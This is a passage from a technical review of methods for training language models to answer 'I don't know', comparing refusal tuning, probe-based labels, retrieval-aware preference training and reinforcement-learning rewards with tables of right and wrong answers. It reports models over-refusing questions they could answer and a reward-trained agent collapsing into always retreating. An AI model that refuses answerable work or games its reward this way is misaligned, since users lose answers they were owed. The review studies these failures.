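Much of GRAIT's caution seems to come from its choice of known examples. When the researchers picked those at random, Llama 3 gave 61.4 right and 20.5 wrong answers per 100 on MMLU, with a THS of 20.0, about the same as R-Tuning's 20.4. When they chose the best-known questions instead, the THS was 36.4. Selecting refusals by gradient therefore did little to raise the THS without a clear contrast between known and unknown examples.

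The training method also affects the results. CRaFT's researchers updated all the weights for TriviaQA, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained only a small set of added ones. For Llama 2 with R-Tuning, the change raised right answers from 41.3 to 52.2 and wrong answers from 18.3 to 35.9. CRaFT's data selection produced a smaller shift in both studies.

### Labels from the model's internal states

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, also discard doubtful examples, but they stop using the model's replies as the final label. They first trained a probe on the model's internal activations to predict which of 10,000 TriviaQA questions the model would answer correctly. The probe draws a flat boundary between known and unknown questions. For a question with activations $x$, the signed distance from the boundary is

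$$d(x)=\frac{w^\top x+b}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the values that the probe learned. With $w=(3,4)$ and $b=-1$, activations of (1, 1) give a distance of 1.2, which puts the question clearly on the known side. Activations of (0.2, 0.2) give 0.08, too close to the boundary to tell.

The method, called GeoDe, measures this distance for the remaining training questions and keeps the 25% farthest from the boundary. Questions on the known side keep their reference answers, and those on the unknown side get "I don't know". A question the model answered correctly by luck can therefore get a refusal as its target.

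The discarded questions do seem to have unreliable labels. When An and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by distance, the probe was barely better than chance on the nearest group and improved steadily with distance. Training Qwen3 8B on the farthest quarter gave a reliability score of 77.6% on TriviaQA, compared with 73.2% for the nearest quarter. This score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for refusing unknown ones.

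On TriviaQA, the version of GeoDe that reads the activations just before the model answers scored higher on reliability than R-Tuning, with 77.1% against 74.4% for Llama 3 8B and 77.6% against 75.0% for Qwen3 8B. Both underlying F1 scores also improved. The paper doesn't report the numbers of right and wrong answers for this test, but they can be roughly estimated from the scores, assuming that both methods spoil equally few answers the model used to get right. By this estimate, GeoDe gave about 4 or 5 more right answers per 100 questions than R-Tuning for Llama 3, and 1 or 2 more wrong ones. For Qwen3, it gave about as many right answers and roughly 2 fewer wrong ones. Neither change is large, but both suggest better choices about when to refuse, not only more refusals.

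An and colleagues report right and wrong answers for a test in which each question came with a passage containing the answer. In a harder version, the prompt also included a related passage without the answer. They compared GeoDe with Probe-Tuning, which uses the probe's labels but keeps the doubtful questions. Both methods can use activations from before or after the model writes its answer. Each cell gives the number of right and wrong answers per 100 questions.

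| Training | Useful passage only | With a distracting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 71.2 / 28.8 | 63.8 / 36.2 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0 / 11.8 | 50.4 / 15.3 |
| Probe-Tuning, before the answer | 67.3 / 13.0 | 63.3 / 16.8 |
| GeoDe, before the answer | 51.5 / 9.2 | 49.1 / 11.4 |
| Probe-Tuning, after the answer | 54.8 / 11.9 | 50.0 / 15.7 |
| GeoDe, after the answer | 55.8 / 9.2 | 53.4 / 13.0 |

With a distracting passage, GeoDe's after-answer version gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning. With only the useful passage, it gave fewer of both. Probe-Tuning's before-answer version did best on over-refusal. With a distracting passage, it cut wrong answers from 36.2 to 16.8 per 100 and lost only half a right answer. An and colleagues rank GeoDe higher because their reliability score gives a lot of weight to refusing questions that the model used to get wrong. But with only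 the useful passage, Probe-Tuning gave 11.5 more right answers and 3.8 more wrong ones than the best GeoDe version, which makes it the better choice unless a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Repeated sampling can also remove doubtful labels without a probe. An and colleagues tried a stricter version of R-Tuning that kept only questions the model got right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. On TriviaQA with Qwen3, this version had a reliability score of 76.2%, between the 75.6% for GeoDe's after-answer version and the 77.6% for its before-answer version. The paper does not compare GeoDe with CRaFT or GRAIT, which also favour clear cases.

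The balance between answers and refusals in the training data still matters after this cleaning. With the dataset fixed at 20,000 examples, increasing the share of known questions led to more right answers but also more wrong ones. An and colleagues acknowledge that their method still makes models refuse questions they could previously answer, and suggest that reducing these refusals further may require changes to pre-training. Preference training, which Cheng and colleagues used to recover right answers, is another option.

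## Refusal training when retrieved text or images fall short

R-Tuning and its successors label a question by what the model can recall, and US-Tuning labels it by whether a passage contains the answer. Many retrieval systems let the model use both its own memory and the passage. A good passage can supply a fact the model lacks, but a bad one can make it miss a question it would otherwise have got right. This makes it harder to decide which training questions the model should refuse.

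### Four states of model and text

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, sort each question with two tests. They test the model's memory by sampling its answers repeatedly without any passages and applying a threshold. They also ask GPT-4o whether the passages contain or directly imply the answer. In a check on 100 cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time, compared with 76% for a search for the answer's wording.

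The two tests sort questions into four states. For each state, the table shows the right response and the share of test questions in it for Llama 2 7B, calculated from the counts for Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

| | Passages contain the answer | Passages lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model can recall the answer | Answer (16%) | Answer from memory, or refuse if only the text may be used (7%) |
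| Model cannot recall the answer | Answer from the passages (44%) | Refuse (34%) |

Let $K_{\text{memory}}$ be the set of questions the model can answer from memory and $K_{\text{text}}$ the set whose passages contain the answer. Sun and colleagues want the model to refuse a question $q$ only when

$$q\notin K_{\text{memory}}\cup K_{\text{text}}$$

Under a text-only rule, the model should refuse whenever $q\notin K_{\text{text}}$. Li and colleagues' ASQA benchmark uses this rule, as does *RefusalBench* (2025), whose prompt forbids outside knowledge. The two rules disagree only when the model knows the answer and the passages lack it. In the photoelectric-effect example, "1905" is wrong under the text-only rule but right if the model may use its own knowledge. A trainer therefore has to choose the rule before writing labels.

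Basing the labels on memory alone does more harm than choosing the wrong one of these rules. It would train Llama 2 to refuse the 44% of questions that it can't answer from memory but could answer from the passages, which are the questions retrieval is meant to help with.

The scheme treats a passage that gives a wrong answer the same as one that lacks the right answer. If the model knows the right answer, it should ignore the passage, but whether it does depends on how convincing the passage is. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which models tended to answer from memory when researchers swapped names in a passage, and a 2024 study in which they readily accepted coherent contrary evidence. If the model doesn't know the answer, the label calls for a refusal, but a fluent false passage may look just like a true one. Training can't teach the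 model to tell them apart unless something in the prompt or the weights reveals the error.

### R-Tuning when the passages are irrelevant

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* measured how irrelevant passages affect models with and without refusal training. The researchers used Qwen models for Chinese questions and Llama models for English ones, mostly with about seven billion parameters. They sorted the questions into Gekhman and colleagues' four categories by how reliably each model answered them without passages. They then labelled HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions as ones the model should answer and the rest as ones it should refuse.

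The researchers then posed questions with no passages, with ten irrelevant ones, or with a mix of helpful and irrelevant ones, such as one helpful passage among ten. They made the irrelevant passages hard to dismiss by choosing ones that resembled the question in wording or meaning.

They compared R-Tuning, which they trained on questions without passages, with in-context fine-tuning, which puts passages into the training prompts. In-context fine-tuning had four versions:

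- **Irrelevant only.** Every training passage is irrelevant. The target is the reference answer if the model knows it from memory, and a refusal if it doesn't.
- **Helpful only.** Every training passage is helpful, and the target is always the reference answer.
- **Mixed passages.** Each prompt has both kinds of passage, and the target is always the reference answer.
- **Combined.** The training set joins the examples from "irrelevant only" and "mixed passages".

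The results below are for Qwen 2.5 7B. The reported rates imply a test of 300 questions, of which the model could answer 152 from memory. Each pair gives the numbers of right and wrong answers per 100 questions, calculated from those rates. Over-refusal is the share of those 152 questions that the model refused to answer.

| Training | No passages | Ten irrelevant | Over-refusal, ten irrelevant | One helpful, nine irrelevant | Over-refusal, one helpful |
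|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 40.0 / 57.3 | 10.7 / 53.0 | 35.5% | 86.3 / 13.7 | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 32.0 / 49.0 | 8.3 / 20.0 | 67.8% | 79.3 / 13.7 | 6.6% |
| Irrelevant only | 40.3 / 49.3 | 33.3 / 24.3 | 27.0% | 64.3 / 12.7 | 17.1% |
| Helpful only | 44.3 / 55.7 | 40.0 / 60.0 | 0% | 82.7 / 17.3 | 0% |
| Mixed passages | 44.0 / 56.0 | 43.0 / 57.0 | 0% | 82.0 / 18.0 | 0% |
| Combined | 40.7 / 57.7 | 41.0 / 53.0 | 2.0% | 82.7 / 17.3 | 0% |

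Adding ten irrelevant passages cut the untuned model's right answers from 40.0 to 10.7 per 100 questions. The model also began refusing to answer, but it did so about as often when it knew the answer from memory (36%) as when it didn't (37%).

R-Tuning made the model refuse far more often in this setting, but not much more selectively. It refused 68% of the known questions and 76% of the unknown ones. These refusals cut wrong answers from 53.0 to 20.0 per 100 and right answers by only 2.3, because the passages had already eliminated most of the right answers. The model trained on irrelevant passages separated known from unknown questions much better, refusing 27% and 58% respectively. It gave four times as many right answers as the R-Tuned model and only slightly more wrong ones.

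The likely reason is that R-Tuning never showed the model a passage. The model could learn which questions to refuse when they came without passages, but it got no practice at recalling a fact with ten distracting texts in the prompt. In-context fine-tuning supplied that practice. The versions trained without refusals support this explanation. They gave 40 to 43 right answers per 100 with irrelevant passages, so the recovery doesn't depend on refusal targets. The refusal targets did reduce the wrong answers. The "irrelevant only" version gave about 10 fewer right answers and 33 fewer wrong ones than the "mixed passages" version, which is a good trade if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 0.3 times the benefit of a right one.

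The same training did harm when a helpful passage was present. Every question in that test had its answer in the prompt, so every refusal was a mistake. The "irrelevant only" model refused 23% of the questions. Per 100 questions, it gave 22 fewer right answers than the untuned model and only one fewer wrong answer. Its training passages were never helpful, so the training favoured deciding from memory alone whether to answer. The over-refusal figure of 17.1% understates the harm because the researchers kept the labels based on memory, which don't count a refusal as a mistake if the model didn't know the answer from memory. The model refused 29% of those questions.

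The "combined" version was trained on examples that cover all four states, with the right response in each. It used the helpful passage, but when given ten irrelevant passages it refused only 10% of the unknown questions. Correct examples for all four states were evidently not enough, perhaps because adding examples that always end in an answer had halved the share of refusals in the training data.

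### Preference pairs for each state

Sun and colleagues got a model to follow the four-state rule. They started with RAAT, a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to answer despite irrelevant passages and that never refused. They then built preference pairs for each state.

If the model's memory or the retrieved passages contain the answer, the reference answer ranks above a refusal. If only one of these sources contains the answer, the reference answer also ranks above the model's mistakes, such as a wrong answer it took from a misleading passage. If neither source contains the answer, a refusal ranks above the model's wrong answers and even above the reference answer, since a right answer could only be a guess. Training combined the DPO loss with the ordinary supervised loss and a small extra task of predicting which of the four states a question was in.

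The table converts the published scores into outcomes per 100 questions. About 66 of every 100 questions were known, meaning at least one source had the answer, and 34 were unknown. The supervised row uses the same four-state labels without preference pairs, and the last two rows use labels from only one source.

| Training | Right answers | Wrong answers | Unknown refused | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
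| RAAT, no refusal training | 46.2 | 53.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised tuning | 24.6 | 11.1 | 27.6 | 36.7 |
| *Divide-Then-Align* | 41.9 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 13.8 |
| Labels from the passages alone | 32.5 | 19.2 | 26.4 | 21.9 |
| Labels from memory alone | 21.5 | 29.0 | 24.3 | 25.3 |

The full method lost about 4 right answers and prevented 32 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a seventh as much harm as a right one does good, which makes this one of the better trade-offs in this literature. With Llama 3 8B, starting from a different retrieval-trained model, right answers rose slightly, from about 43 to 46 per 100, while wrong answers fell from 53 to 22.

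With supervised tuning, the model refused 81% of unknown questions, compared with 65% for the full method, but it also refused 56% of known questions, compared with 21%. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern with questions answered from memory, where preference training recovered many of the answers that supervised tuning had lost. The balance of the data probably contributed. In the tests of other settings, a refusal was the preferred response in 70% of the training examples, and supervised tuning on such a set does little to discourage refusing.

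In the single-source rows, training on labels from memory alone gave half as many right answers as the full method, and more wrong ones. Labels from the passages alone did better, because they are wrong only for the small group of questions that the model can answer without help. In that group, the model trained on them answered 43% correctly, compared with 69% for the full method. The untuned Llama 2 had answered 86%, so *Divide-Then-Align* also loses some of what the model could recall.

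These results depend on training and test questions coming from the same three datasets and on labels made with similar tests. *Trust-Align*, the method of *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024), instead follows the text-only rule, training models to refuse when the retrieved documents are insufficient, regardless of what they remember. A prompt can impose the same rule without training. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tried the prompt from *RefusalBench* on questions about the video game Minecraft.

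The benchmark has 700 questions with answers in an archived copy of a game's wiki and 300 about features added to the wiki after that copy was made. Models can normally use both the retrieved passages and their memory. When the prompt restricted them to the passages, they declined many of the answerable questions. Some of those refusals may be correct under that restriction, because the benchmark's standard retriever misses the intended passage for 9% of the answerable questions.

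Thakur and colleagues also distinguish admitting ignorance from claiming that something doesn't exist. When they asked how many armour points copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that there was no such item, so it would give zero. The item does exist, but the archived wiki predates it. A passage that doesn't mention something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. A search for refusal phrases could easily count Qwen's reply as caution, although it makes a false claim and gives a wrong number.

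### Images that do not settle the question

An image can also lack the answer to a question. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL 7B and two sizes of InternVL3, all of which accept both images and text. The 900 test questions came from MoHoBench, a benchmark of questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying image. Some depend on context outside the image, some have a false premise, some describe their object too vaguely, and some are subjective or philosophical.

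The researchers kept each image and question fixed and changed the instructions. In the plain condition, the model saw only the image and the question. In the evidence condition, they also asked it to refuse if the image didn't provide enough evidence. In the safety condition, they asked it to refuse only harmful requests, and in the general condition, to refuse anything that "should not be answered". The safety condition was a control. None of the questions was harmful, so a model that followed the safety instruction should have answered normally.

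Before any special training, the evidence instruction raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points, while the safety instruction changed them by −2 to +13 points, so the models were responding mainly to what the instruction meant. Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it also had an effect, lowering refusals by about 8 points for both InternVL3 models and raising them by 15 for Qwen.

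Suresh and colleagues then trained each model on 10,000 examples with four methods. Two of them, supervised tuning and DPO, also appeared in the experiments on memory. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised training, and SimPO is a preference method that needs no reference model. A judge model gave each reply one main label: an attempted answer, a refusal that cites missing evidence, a refusal on safety grounds or a refusal without a clear reason. It also flagged mixed responses, which contain both refusal language and a real attempt to answer. The table gives the refusal rate in the plain condition, with the rate of mixed responses in brackets.

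| Model | Untuned | Supervised tuning | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B | 13.9% (1.8%) | 87.7% (27.9%) | 83.9% (33.2%) | 40.4% (2.1%) | 20.0% (2.8%) |
| InternVL3 8B | 26.6% (1.6%) | 90.3% (17.1%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 31.1% (1.0%) | 27.7% (1.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.7% (2.4%) | 94.9% (17.7%) | 94.2% (22.3%) | 88.7% (24.1%) | 38.9% (2.6%) |

Supervised tuning and ORPO raised refusal rates to between 83.9% and 94.9% without any instruction to refuse. With the evidence instruction, the rates were between 96.7% and 99.9%. DPO's effect depended heavily on the model, and SimPO changed little.

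Suresh and colleagues use "clean abstention" to mean a reply that withholds the answer because the evidence is missing, without then offering one. A high refusal rate can overstate how often this happens, because the judge may give refusal as the main label for a mixed reply, which both refuses and attempts an answer. For the small InternVL3 model after ORPO, 33.2% of replies were mixed, but only 16.1% had attempted answer as their main label. At least 17% of all replies were therefore mixed but counted as refusals. This means that between 51% and 67% of replies refused without attempting an answer, well below the reported refusal rate of 83.9%.

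This is the partial abstention that Wen and colleagues describe. It matters because a reader who gets a disclaimer followed by a guess still has the guess, and a program that extracts the answer may drop the disclaimer. Mixed responses account for only part of the effect of training. When the researchers excluded every pair of replies that contained a mixed one, ORPO's increase for this model fell only from 70.0 to 64.5 points.

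Nearly all the refusals after supervised tuning and ORPO cited missing evidence. A model can learn that explanation along with the refusal, so this is only limited support for the claim that the models recognise what they do not know. About a third of the test questions were subjective or philosophical, and the untuned models refused at most 6% of those. An opinion may be an acceptable reply to some of them, so part of the increase in refusals after tuning may not be an improvement.

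The researchers checked for indiscriminate refusal in two ways. None of the trained models refused to explain what was in any of the 176 test images. Accuracy on MMMU, a broad exam with images, changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points, and every confidence interval included zero. These results show that the models don't refuse everything. However, a request for a description looks quite different from the benchmark's questions, and Yang and colleagues found that learned refusals depend strongly on format.

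Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matched answerable questions, such as ones in the same style about details the image does show, so they did not measure over-refusal on ordinary visual questions. Testing with answerable questions could change the conclusion considerably, as it did for the Qwen model trained on irrelevant passages, whose needless refusals became obvious only when a passage contained the answer.

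## Rewarding "I don't know" with reinforcement learning

Supervised refusal training teaches the model to imitate replies chosen before training starts. It gives no feedback on the replies the model would produce itself, and the labels can become outdated as the model changes. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several replies of its own to each training question, an automatic check scores them, and the update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Cheng and colleagues' early PPO experiment used a learned reward model as the scorer. Later work mostly checks replies against a reference answer, so what the model learns about refusing depends on the score a refusal gets.

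### Scores that favour guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations persist because the usual scoring favours guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so a refusal is never the best reply, however little the model knows. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while a refusal earns none.

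Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score this way. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may score a refusal lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Benchmarks affect training indirectly, because developers want good scores, and directly when a developer uses the same scoring as the reward.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. If a model earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and $-w$ for a wrong answer, it should answer only when its confidence $q$ exceeds $w/(1+w)$. The same rule earlier matched Ik thresholds to penalties. The threshold is 1/2 when $w=1$ and 3/4 when $w=3$. By answering, a model that is 60% confident expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points when $w=1$ and to lose 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 points when $w=3$.

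Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the confidence threshold $t$ in the prompt, along with the penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) If the prompt leaves the penalty out, a cautious model scores better than a bold one only when the penalty is high. A model that is told the threshold can adjust its caution to match.

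OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, illustrates the problem with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA.

| Reply | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Refused | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini, the older model, leads by 2 percentage points. Any penalty above 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer puts the newer model ahead. The newer model got 46% of its attempted answers right, compared with 24% for o4-mini. But at a penalty of 1 it would score −4 per 100 questions, slightly worse than refusing everything, so it still answered too often for a user who minds errors that much. The comparison shows what accuracy leaves out, but it doesn't test a training method, because the two models, both from 2025, differ in much more than their willingness to refuse.

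### A reward with three values

*TruthRL* puts the penalty into the reward. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each reply with the others that the model gave to the same question. For $G$ replies with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of reply $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

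Training raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers that of replies with a negative one. Suppose a model gives eight replies to a question, of which four are right, two are wrong and two are refusals. The mean reward is 0.25, so the refusals have an advantage of −0.30 and become less likely. If one reply is right, five are wrong and two are refusals, the mean is −0.5. The refusals then have an advantage of +0.71 and become more likely, although the right answer has a larger advantage of +2.12. Refusals have a positive advantage whenever fewer than half of the attempted answers are right, which is the same threshold of 1/2 as before. This method doesn't require anyone to label questions as known or unknown.

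With a two-way reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. The model learns nothing from a group that contains only refusals and wrong answers. If the group also contains right answers, refusals and wrong answers both score lower than those.

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other datasets. The table shows right and wrong answers per 100 questions, averaged over all four datasets. "Rejection sampling" is supervised tuning on the model's own reasoning traces that end in a right answer or, for unknown questions, in "I don't know".

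| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, memory only | Llama 3.1 8B, retrieved text | Qwen2.5 7B, memory only | Qwen2.5 7B, retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 / 53.1 | 37.7 / 54.1 | 22.7 / 61.4 | 38.6 / 46.5 |
| Plain tuning | 24.8 / 75.2 | 41.1 / 58.9 | 21.3 / 78.7 | 40.9 / 59.1 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 | 40.1 / 48.8 | 9.8 / 11.3 | 37.7 / 35.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 31.7 / 56.8 | 37.7 / 53.5 | 23.8 / 48.4 | 41.1 / 30.2 |
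| Two-way reward | 36.7 / 63.3 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 47.9 / 50.1 |
| Three-way reward (*TruthRL*) | 31.0 / 20.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because only the reward differs. The three-way reward led to 6 to 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. That is a net benefit if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 0.3 times the benefit of a right one. Compared with the prompted Llama answering from memory, *TruthRL* gave only one fewer right answer per 100 questions and almost 33 fewer wrong ones, which is among the best results in this literature for memory-based questions.

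*TruthRL* also leads R-Tuning by a wide margin, but that comparison is less controlled. The supervised baselines were trained to refuse a question only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, so a question that the model gets right 1% of the time would keep an answer as its target 92% of the time. *TruthRL*'s reward and the score used to compare the methods both favour refusing such a question. The baselines were therefore trained to answer at a much lower chance of being right than the score favours, which may be why rejection sampling hardly reduced Llama's wrong answers. A fairer baseline would label a question unknown when fewer than half of the samples are right, roughly as phi-4's developers did.

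R-Tuning also learned from bare reference answers, while *TruthRL* let the model reason before answering. The difference shows up on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that none of the models trained on. Prompted Llama got 83.0% right, but plain tuning cut that to 16.3%, probably because it taught the model to answer without working through the problem. The R-Tuned model refused 91.3% of the problems. *TruthRL* got 84.6% right and refused 2.7%, so it rarely refused problems it could solve. Rejection sampling, which keeps the reasoning, got 79.5% right and refused under 1%, which suggests that much of R-Tuning's failure came from the missing reasoning rather than from supervised training itself.

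Changing the reward for a refusal moves the threshold for answering. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal $a$, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right, $q$, is greater than $(1+a)/2$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats $a$ as an adjustable setting, and Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG with retrieved text.

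| Reward for refusing | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They prefer a reward of zero for refusals because it gives the highest truthfulness score, defined as right answers minus wrong ones. That score also gives a refusal zero points, so the reward that scores best is the one that matches the test. Someone who considers a wrong answer three times as harmful would prefer the setting in the last row.

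Wei and colleagues also tried combining the two approaches, giving an extra point for refusing questions that the 256 samples had marked as unknown. Average truthfulness with retrieved text fell from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to labels that became outdated as the model changed. *REIN* (2026) instead takes its labels from the replies sampled during training, rewarding "I don't know" only if none of the current replies is right. This keeps the labels up to date, but they are lenient in the same way as Yang and colleagues' rule. *KARL* (2026) describes another method, MASH, which trains a model to look things up when it is unsure and then treats each attempted search as a refusal.

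### What correctness-only rewards do to refusal

Reinforcement learning alone does not teach a model to say "I don't know", because its most common form rewards only correct answers. In *TruthRL*'s tests, this binary reward nearly eliminated refusals. Without retrieved documents, Llama refused about 15% of questions with prompting alone and none after training with this reward.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found the same loss after training on mathematics. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In every prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Even so, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%, and the other models also refused less.

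They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by deleting a condition, making it vague or contradicting it. One puzzle gives the average of a run of consecutive integers after one of them is erased. The altered version omits the fact that the run starts at 1, so it has no unique answer. A model trained only for correctness assumed that there were 18 numbers and gave an answer anyway.

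| Test | Measure | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, correctness only | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, 10% unanswerable | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, correctness only | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems | Refusals | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| SelfAware, unanswerable part | Refusals | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| GSM8K | Accuracy | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| MATH-500 | Accuracy | 72% | 72% | 43% | 40% |
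| AMC 2023 | Accuracy | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

The two versions differ only in that tenth of the data and in what it rewards, so the replacement brought refusal back, though it also lost a few right answers. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely refused more when 10% of the data was replaced and needed 30%. With 50% replaced, Llama's average accuracy on the solvable problems dropped from about 36% to 25%.

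Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, citing the jump on SelfAware, which contains no mathematics. But they tested only its unanswerable part, where a model that refuses most questions outside mathematics would score just as well. The reward also favours guessing over admitting ignorance when a problem is solvable but too hard for the model, because a refusal earns nothing and a guess might earn a point. The labels are also noisy. A manual check found that only 87% of o3-mini's edits had worked as intended.

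Training a model to reason does not always make it attempt more questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering, attempted fewer questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggests that the extra reasoning may help them recognise when they don't know an answer. The effect of reinforcement learning on refusal evidently depends on the reward and the data.

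### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

"I don't know" is not much help to someone who has left a number out of a question, so *Abstain-R1* also rewards the model for saying what is missing. In one of its examples, the question defines $x$ through an equation and asks for $x^2+y$ without defining $y$. The model should decline to answer and point out that $y$ is undefined.

The researchers first gave Qwen2.5 3B Instruct supervised training on about 4,600 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They then trained it with GRPO on Shi and colleagues' mathematics data, in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. A small checking model compared each explanation with a reference. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the model received the following rewards.

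| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal, right explanation | Refusal, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | none possible | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

This reward differs from *TruthRL*'s in an important way, because on an answerable question a refusal scores below a wrong answer. Let $u$ be the probability that the question is unanswerable and $p$ the chance of solving it if it isn't. Even if the model would explain the gap perfectly, refusing is better only when

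$$u-(1-u)>(1-u)\,p,\quad\text{or}\quad u>\frac{1+p}{2+p}$$

A model with no chance of solving a problem ($p=0$) should therefore still guess unless the question is more likely than not to be defective. *Abstain-R1* trains a model to find faults in questions, and its results are weak evidence of how a model would handle facts missing from its weights.

The main test has about 2,900 questions, most of them from the same collections as the supervised examples. All figures are percentages.

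| Model | Answerable, right | Answerable, refused | Unanswerable, refused | Unanswerable, refused and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untuned | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| With five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Supervised stage only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Supervised training on all the data | 47.1 | 24.1 | 78.4 | 63.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
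| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| *Abstain-R1* | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

The 3B model refused more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, and correctly explained more of the gaps. But it also refused answerable questions more than twice as often, and answered 21 fewer per 100 correctly. Adding five worked examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raises the untuned model's refusal rate from 9.4% to 59.2%. Much of the apparent gain from training therefore comes from showing the model what kind of reply is expected.

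The researchers say the method preserves performance on answerable questions. This is true compared with the untuned model, but the method gets 10 fewer right answers per 100 than the version trained without unanswerable questions. The lost refusals in that version (4.4%) are another instance of the tax that Shi and colleagues describe.

Supervised training on all the data is the most useful control, since it uses the reinforcement-learning questions for the same number of training steps. Per 100 questions of each kind, it refused 10 more unanswerable ones than *Abstain-R1*, but got 10 fewer answerable ones right and 6 more wrong. If both kinds are equally common, *Abstain-R1* does better overall unless a wrong answer does at least about 2.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the balance for ordinary use, but supervised training remained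 the better choice for a very cautious system. The supervised examples also required answers from a much stronger model, which reinforcement learning did not.

The gain was much smaller on Abstain-QA, a test from outside the training collections. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, with little change in accuracy or over-refusal.

Reinforcement learning alone raised refusals almost as much as the full method, so the supervised stage was mainly needed for the explanations. But a reward can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces. If a model refuses 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight replies will contain a refusal. The starting model here already refused 9.4% of the unanswerable questions, and Meta had already used supervised refusals in post-training the Llama model used in *TruthRL*. Reward methods have so far mostly refined a behaviour that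 supervised training introduced.

### When the reward leads to refusing everything

A reward for refusing can also teach a model to refuse too often. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to cross a maze, with 1 point for reaching the goal, 0 for failing and $c$ points for retreating to a safe square. Standard training soon produced a network that always retreated at every value of $c$ they tried from 0.3 upwards. At 0.1, the network stopped retreating altogether. A language model trained to abstain on mathematics problems could collapse in the same way. These tasks test skill rather than factual knowledge, but the reward causes the collapse, so the same problem would arise with factual questions.

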